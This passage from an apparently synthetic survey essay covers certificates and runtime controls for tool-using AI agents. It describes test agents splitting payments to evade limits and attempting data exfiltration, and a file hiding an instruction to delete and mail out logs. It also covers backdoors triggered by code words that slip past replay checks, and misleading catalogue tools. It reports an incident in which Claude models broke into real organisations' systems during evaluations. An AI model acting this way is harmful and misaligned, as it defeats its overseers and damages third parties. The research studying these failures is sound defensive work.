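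Wu and colleagues tested their system in two scenarios with models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one, an agent tried to get round a transfer limit by splitting a payment into smaller ones. In the other, it spent 12 rounds trying to move data out of a company network. They report that no attacks succeeded, that there were no false alarms, and that the core logical check took 0.44 milliseconds on average. They describe the tests as illustrations of the mechanism, not statistical evidence of security.

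In *No Certificate, No Execution*, Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi (2026) give the example of a rule that allows five queries to a protected database. A sixth query breaks the rule, even though each query is permitted on its own. The Airlock can enforce such a rule if its recorded state counts earlier queries. Liu Yanglet and colleagues instead have the agent submit its whole planned trace. A checker called the Permissibility Machine certifies the plan, rejects it or refers it to a person or a stronger checker, and the agent may run only certified plans.

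This certificate can combine signed approvals, records of sources, calculations that others can repeat and cryptographic proofs, and need not be a mathematical proof. An approval should be tied to a hash of the plan, so that an agent can't get approval for one payment and then change the recipient. If a tool behaves differently from the plan, the system must halt, undo the action or call for help before any irreversible step.

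The main safety theorem in *No Certificate, No Execution* takes two lines. It assumes that every certified plan is permissible and that only certified plans run, and concludes that every plan that runs is permissible. Building a checker that meets the first assumption is the difficult part, and the paper leaves this to each application. This position paper reports no experiments.

Some evidence is too sensitive to show to a checker. An auditor may need to know that an agent made at most five queries to a medical database without learning whose records it looked up. Liu Yanglet and colleagues propose a zero-knowledge certificate that would prove the agent stayed within the limit without revealing its queries. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* also proposes cryptographic certificates for agents' actions. Proving that a short record follows a rule should take much less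 computation than proving a language model's whole run, but the record must be complete.

| Design | Who supplies the justification | What the gate checks | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Carrying Contracts* | the agent, or a separate prover working for it | a Lean proof covering every modelled outcome of one call | nothing with an agent |
| Koomullil | the system around the model, using Lean | conditions before and after each action, linked across the run | 67% of injected unsafe actions blocked; no false blocks |
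| Wu and colleagues | z3 | whether the request is consistent with the state and the rules | no successful attacks or false alarms in the transfer scenario; 0.44 ms per check |
| Liu Yanglet and colleagues | the agent gathers evidence; a separate checker certifies it | a certificate for the whole plan | nothing |
| Zero-knowledge certificates | whoever holds the private data | a cryptographic proof that the hidden record obeys a rule | nothing in Liu Yanglet and colleagues' proposal |

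### Who finds the proofs

Only the Airlock makes an agent's progress depend on its skill at proving theorems. The agent's own model can leave the proofs to Lean's automation or a specialised prover. A bad prover can delay the agent but can't cause an unsafe call to be executed.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* predicts that most obligations will be routine. Existing automation can easily handle sums such as 900 + 1,100 ≤ 2,000 and checks against a short list. For harder obligations, the paper cites language models trained to write Lean proofs and a report of a language model developing a substantial proof about a compiler. Other work supports this optimism. Philipp's agents proved several checkers correct, and Cao and colleagues' agent proved an inequality that a solver had failed to prove.

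None of these provers worked under a deadline like the Airlock's. A hotel offer may expire in minutes, and a proof that arrives after the agreed number of cycles is useless. The paper assumes that an agent takes seconds to prepare a request but gives no measurements. For packet filters, Necula and Lee's prover took thousands of times as long to find a proof as the kernel took to check it, which is a rough guide to the imbalance.

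A safe call can fail to get a proof for several reasons:

- The obligation is true, but the agent doesn't find a proof in time.
- The obligation is true, but no proof exists in the logic that the checker uses.
- The tool's model is too cautious. If it allowed for a 10% surcharge that the hotel never adds, a booking of €1,050 on top of €900 could reach €2,055, so the obligation would be false.
- The agent can't see a fact that the proof needs.

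In each case, the call doesn't run. The agent can look for another proof, gather more information or choose a different action. If nothing works, the control routine eventually ends the contract and returns the family's money. The family doesn't get a trip, but it is no worse off under the contract's terms.

Liu Yanglet and colleagues suggest a way to measure this loss. Let G be the share of an agent's plans that are impermissible, m the share that are permissible but get no certificate, and u the share that are impermissible but get one anyway. The share of plans that can run is then

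1 − G − m + u.

Suppose an agent makes 100 plans, 80 of them permissible, and a sound checker certifies 60 of the permissible ones. Then G = 0.2, m = 0.2 and u = 0. The agent can run 60% of its plans and loses a quarter of the permissible ones. If the agent has to supply the proofs, m depends on its skill at proving as well as on the checker.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that formal contracts take too much effort to write, and a family booking a holiday won't write logical formulas. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* argues that most contracts involve the same few operations, so specialists could prepare templates and reusable modules. A payment module, for example, records every payment instruction before sending it. It comes with a proof that the recorded total is never below the amount charged, as long as the provider respects its limits. Contracts with different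 budgets could all use that proof. An AI assistant could draft the remaining clauses and look for unwanted outcomes that they would allow, such as a hotel booking that doesn't match the flight.

Reuse would spread the effort over many contracts but not remove it, because whoever combines a payment module with a booking module must still show that neither causes changes that the other's proof rules out. Liu Yanglet and colleagues answer the objection differently. They ask for strong certificates only where mistakes have serious consequences. An action without outside effects would need only a log entry, while an irreversible payment would need evidence of authorisation, risk checks and an audit record. This is more realistic for a company whose agents take thousands of actions a day, although someone must classify the actions correctly.

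A second difficulty is that some clauses depend on judgements no formula can make, such as whether a hotel suits a family. In the travel contract, the parties agree on a language model with a fixed prompt and treat its rating as final. This makes the clause precise enough for a proof, and recording the answer stops the agent from asking again until it gets a better one. But the rating model, unlike the agent's own language model, is part of the trusted base. A hotel could write its description to inflate its rating, and every proof that used the rating would still be valid. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* recommends testing the rating model on borderline and deliberately misleading examples before signing.

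The paper also proves that the obligation is the weakest condition any safe gate can impose, which responds to the possible objection that a gate this strict will stop useful work. If a gate with the same tool models and the same view of the state allows a call whose obligation is false, it accepts a call that may break the contract. Any rule-based gate that is proven safe could also run inside the Airlock, because its proof would justify every call the rule allows.

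The theorem is a good answer to the objection that the conditions are needlessly strict, but it covers calls whose obligations are true, and an agent may not be able to find a proof for all of them. In practice, an agent may finish more work under a simple rule that takes a millisecond to evaluate than under a more permissive gate that has to wait for a proof. The paper therefore recommends that future tests report completed tasks and total costs as well as violations.

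## Agents whose tools and environments can change

Suppose the shop's agent handled a refund yesterday, and a checker confirmed that the trace obeys every rule. That result covers only yesterday's run. If the same request arrives tomorrow, the payment tool may time out instead of reporting success, and the agent may then pay the refund twice. The agent may also act differently even if nothing around it has changed, because language models usually choose their tokens at random.

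The state can also change between a check and the action it permits. For example, a manager may withdraw approval for a €150 refund a second after a gate confirms it, and the payment may still go through. One remedy is for the payment system to check the approval and pay in a single step that nothing can interrupt, but this works only if one system controls both the approval and the payment. The Airlock's proofs account for such changes only if its tool models are complete.

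### What replay can establish

If an agent made a payment for a shop yesterday, an auditor can't repeat the run exactly today, because the payment tool would now return a message that the shop has already paid. The auditor therefore has to give the model the recorded tool results and compare only its output with the original. Even a perfect match doesn't show what the agent would have done if a tool had returned a different result.

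Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, works out what replays can establish about an agent that may secretly run a different model from the one it declares. The comparison counts the positions where two outputs have the same character and divides by the length of the longer output. A replay passes if this share is at least some threshold θ. Let p be the probability that the declared model and the actual one fail this test on a random prompt. If n independent prompts all pass, the usual binomial bound gives, with confidence 1 − α,

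p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n).

If all 50 replays pass, p is at most 8.8% with 99% confidence. If all 200 pass, it is at most 2.3%. Zhou calls this result bounded divergence. The bound assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. A model that misbehaves only when a customer mentions a certain code word could pass all 50 replays, because ordinary prompts would almost never contain the word.

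The bound is also uninformative if the threshold is too easy to pass. Zhou sent the same prompts repeatedly to nine models at temperature 0. The average match between two runs of the same model ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. The low scores are partly due to the way a single extra character shifts everything after it. Outputs from different models had an average match of 0.114. Zhou suggests a threshold of θ = 0.10 for prose, which is below the average for different models, so passing the test is weak evidence that the model is the declared one. A stricter threshold would often reject an honest provider of Kimi K2.5.

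Zhou also planted three kinds of backdoor in three open models. Replaying ten prompts caught about 99% of the altered models. They were easy to catch because the retraining had also changed their ordinary answers. An attacker who preserved those answers would probably be harder to catch.

If nobody can replay one of the agents in a sequence, the evidence for every agent after it is weaker. Replaying the next agent can show that it processed its input faithfully, but not which model produced that input.

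Zhou proposes a separate safeguard against changes to the tools. Each agent gets a signed certificate containing a hash of its list of tools, and any change to the list blocks the agent's access until a person or organisation authorises it again. The hash covers a tool's code if that code is public. Otherwise it covers only the name, version and description of the interface, so a company can change what its tool does without changing the hash.

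### One certificate for every controller behind a filter

A certificate can cover future runs only if it has a model of how the environment responds. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, estimate this model from ordinary logs. They treat the language model as an unknown controller and put a filter between it and its tools. Their certificate bounds the probability of irreversible harm within a fixed number of tool calls, whichever language model makes the calls.

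A transcript can grow without limit, so engineers first reduce it to a few true-or-false facts. In Baheri and Wei's file-system example, the facts are whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it may write, whether it has confirmation, and whether it has issued a destructive call. Each combination of these four facts is a state, so there are at most 16 states. The filter lists the permitted tools for each state. It always permits HALT, which ends the run and hands control to a person.

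The logs show how often each next state followed a given state and action. The estimates need a margin of error, which Baheri and Wei measure by adding up the differences between the estimated and the true probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, none of these sums exceeds its radius

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2)R/δ ) ),

where n is the number of recorded visits to the state and action, k is the number of possible next states, and R is the number of state–action pairs with an uncertain result. For 1,000 visits, 2 possible next states, 50 such pairs and δ = 0.05, the fraction inside the logarithm is 2 × 50/0.05 = 2,000. Its logarithm is about 7.6, so

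β = √(0.002 × 7.6) ≈ 0.12.

With only two outcomes, an error in one probability produces an equal and opposite error in the other, so each can be off by about 0.06. If 1% of logged visits had a harmful result, the certificate has to allow for a rate of about 7%.

An agent's experience affects what it does next, so the number of visits to a pair can depend on the results of earlier visits. For example, an agent that gives up on a tool after its first failure produces a different number of visits from one that never sees a failure. Baheri and Wei therefore fix n for every pair before they look at the logs, use exactly the first n visits and discard the rest. If a pair has fewer than n visits, they allow any probabilities for its possible results. They therefore treat an action that never appears in the logs as certain to have its worst listed result.

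Let Vₖ(s) be the highest possible probability of reaching harm within k more calls from state s. It is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after HALT. For any other state,

Vₖ(s) = the largest value of Σ q(s′)·Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the program considers every permitted action and every set of probabilities q within the radius. It starts at k = 0 and works upwards. Taking the maximum over actions is what makes the certificate independent of the model. However a model uses the transcript, it can't do worse than picking the riskiest permitted action each time. If the resulting risk is above the agreed budget, the program forbids actions one at a time until it fits. The shop could then replace its language model without computing a new certificate.

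The margins add up quickly over a run. Suppose an agent can repeat an action ten times, and harm is listed as a possible result but never occurred in 1,000 visits. The certificate must allow for a 6.2% risk per call, or 47% over ten calls. Reducing the ten-call risk to 5% would take about 145,000 visits without harm. An exact binomial limit with the same error allowance would need only about 1,350, because Baheri and Wei's radius isn't designed for events that were never observed.

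### Seven controllers and 1,050 episodes

Baheri and Wei first tested the method in a simulated grid where they knew the true probabilities. They built filters from 200 separate sets of logs, and the true worst-case risk never exceeded the certified risk. However, the bound was loose. With 12,000 logged episodes, the certified risk averaged 7.4% and the true risk 0.8%.

The file-system test used 4,000 logged episodes from a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A simpler filter that treated the estimated probabilities as exact certified zero risk and forbade nothing. With that filter in place, an adversarial controller caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter stopped the same adversary by forbidding 4.2% of the state–action pairs.

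They then ran seven controllers behind that filter for 150 episodes each. One was the scripted agent, and the others were Qwen2.5 models of three sizes at two temperatures. In 39 of each controller's episodes, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. None of the 1,050 episodes ended unsafely. The table shows the five controllers for which Baheri and Wei list results.

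| Controller | Unsafe without filter | Unsafe with filter | Completed without filter | Completed with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

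The 3-billion-parameter model completed more tasks with the filter because it had been changing permissions before requesting confirmation. When the filter blocked that call, the model requested confirmation.

If a controller causes no harm in 150 episodes, we can say with 95% confidence that its rate of harm is at most 2%. The certificate for this sandbox rounds to zero, apparently because the blocked calls cut every listed route to harm. If so, the lack of harm mostly confirms that the filter works as programmed, and the grid tests the statistics better. Baheri and Wei also built the sandbox themselves and used the same rules for logging and testing.

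### Whether the chosen facts are enough

The certificate's most important assumption is that the facts include everything in the transcript that affects what happens next. Suppose the shop's engineers record whether a refund has been approved but not whether the agent has already paid it. The response to a second payment request then depends on whether the refund was already paid, but the estimated probabilities average over paid and unpaid refunds.

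Logs can reveal some omissions. Baheri and Wei test whether the next state depends on the previous one once the current state and action are known. With all the facts included, the test found no such dependence in the 15 sandbox state–action pairs that had enough data. When they removed the fact about confirmation, 4 of 7 pairs failed. Because the test covers only situations in the logs and looks back only one state, it can show that a set of facts is incomplete but cannot confirm that it is complete.

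Engineers can instead declare a limit, η, on how much the omitted history can change the probabilities, measured in the same way as the radius. The certified risk over T calls then rises by at most Tη/2. For ten calls and η = 0.02, that adds up to 10 percentage points. Nobody can measure η over every possible transcript, so it remains an assumption.

The lists of possible tool results must also include every result that can happen, because leaving one out breaks the guarantee. Including results that never happen only loosens the bound. Suppose an update lets the delete tool follow a link from an ordinary folder into a protected one. The old logs won't show this, and the certificate will classify the deletion as harmless. In my shop example, a payment provider could create the same problem by changing what its tool does after a timeout.

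Halting must also be safe, which is a reasonable assumption for an agent editing files but less so for one that has moved half of a company's records to a new database. Finally, the environment must respond in the same way to every controller. A file system meets this condition as long as the state or action includes details such as the path, but a customer may not, since a more persuasive model can get a different answer with the same "send message" tool. Replacing the model without a new certificate is therefore easier to justify for software tools than for conversations with people.

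Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a false assumption of this sort. The prompts said that Claude models had no internet access, but misconfigured machines gave them access, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. A proof that assumed a sealed network would have remained mathematically valid during these attacks.

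### A catalogue that strangers can add to

Some agents search for tools in a public catalogue, where anyone can publish a tool with any name and description. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) measures how well agents choose tools when strangers add entries. Its method, LLMCert-T, starts with 300 genuine tools. A search program shortlists ten for each request, and a language model picks one.

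Another language model writes five extra entries per round, adapting them to the tool the agent chose in the previous round. Some have labels that suggest authority, such as "[official]" or "v2", but don't do what the user needs. Others are near-duplicates that push the right tool off the shortlist. A trial lasts ten rounds and counts as a success only if the agent chooses a suitable tool in every round. Yeon and colleagues run 1,000 trials and calculate a binomial upper limit on the probability of success.

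The limit was about 20% for both kinds of entry. On the original catalogue, the four models Yeon and colleagues tested had lower limits of 69% to 75% for a single choice. These figures aren't directly comparable, since getting ten choices right is harder than getting one right. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, they also report that a single round lowered the upper limit from 81% without added tools to 50% with the false claims of authority and 55% with the near-duplicates.

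When the shortlist was guaranteed to include a suitable tool, the ten-round limit for false claims of authority rose only to 43%, so the model often chose the wrong tool even when a suitable one was available. None of five existing defences raised the limit above 45% for either kind of entry. The four models had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show how larger models would perform.

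An upper limit on success certifies that a system is unreliable under the stated conditions. It can justify rejecting an agent but not deploying one. The limit applies only to catalogues like those the generator produces, and a real catalogue may contain fewer misleading tools or better-designed ones. Zhou's hashes would enforce a fixed list of approved tools, which avoids the problem by giving up the open catalogue.

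Even if an agent's list of tools is fixed, certifying the agent remains difficult if something else changes later. Singh (2026) argues in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that testing before certification cannot bound the behaviour of a system that changes afterwards.

### Contracts between the parts of a system

Engineers can at least make such dependencies explicit with an *assume-guarantee contract*, which states that a component will have a property, perhaps with some minimum probability, as long as an assumption about its surroundings holds. The shop's filter might guarantee that no unapproved refund leaves the account, assuming that the payment tool never pays twice. The payment company might guarantee this, assuming that each request has its own number. The contracts form a chain when one component's guarantee supplies the next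 one's assumption.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three such layers for agents. Their example is a care robot that a language model directs to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18:

- The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's policies before the robot observes anything.
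- The operational layer checks whether the robot may act in the present surroundings. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so this layer blocks that visit.
- The functional layer controls the robot's movements, for example with barrier functions, and stops it if a resident steps into the corridor.

If the layers keep their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

P(all three hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

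If each layer is safe with a probability of 99%, the whole system is safe with a probability of at least 97%. This holds even if the layers tend to fail together, as they might if they all use the same language model.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer could do the whole job, because the necessary information becomes available at three different times. A single program could run at all three times, but they say it would still contain the three stages internally, so the disagreement is partly about definitions. More practically, they argue that separate stages let people test each part and see which one failed.

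The probabilities are hard to estimate. Steps in a run depend on earlier steps, so the usual formulas for independent samples don't apply. The shop would also have to estimate the probabilities again if it replaced its language model. Baheri and Wei avoid these problems by assuming the worst permitted behaviour, which gives a looser bound.

In an ordinary contract, any breach of the assumption voids the guarantee. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer contracts in which a small breach weakens the guarantee only slightly. These contracts require a measure of how far apart two behaviours are. Such measures exist for times and physical quantities but not yet for the meaning of an agent's plan.

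### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

In 2024, David Dalrymple and other researchers proposed *guaranteed safe AI*, which applies this kind of reasoning to advanced AI in general. The proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification.

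The main objection is that nobody has an adequate world model. A travel contract needs to describe only a few tools, but a proof that a new drug or an economic plan won't harm people would need a model of cells or markets, and of how people respond. A proof checker can't detect a mistake in that model. A capable AI might make the problem worse, because its search for effective plans can find ones that exploit a gap in the model.

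One reply is that a world model doesn't have to predict what will happen, as long as it covers everything that could happen. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, from a research programme based on similar ideas, calls for models that can represent both known probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. Baheri and Wei's radius does this on a small scale. But each extra possibility makes proofs harder to find, and a model that allows for almost anything would rule out nearly every useful action.

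Ammann also wants monitors that compare observations with the model while the system runs and report discrepancies. These help when errors show up gradually, but they protect less against a single irreversible action, because the first discrepancy may appear only when the harm occurs.

A third reply is to start with domains that already have good models, such as software. The rules of a programming language determine what a program does, except when the hardware or underlying software is faulty, so a proof about software has a much firmer basis than one about a society. I find this reply the most convincing, although it gives up the claim to cover AI in general. None of the three replies includes a way to model the surroundings of an agent that can write to anyone and use any online service.

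The programme Ammann directs is part of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research. It began in mid-2024 and originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". The programme's early plans included interfaces in which AI assistants would help people write and review world models and specifications.

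In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for changing course. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to building tools for formal modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The new focus favours systems that are easier to model, though neither reason is that world models had proved impossible.

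Dalrymple, who launched the programme, is now its technical advisor, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. By May 2026, the work on tools was fully funded, but some money for applications remained. ARIA expects its open call to support only a few projects, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.
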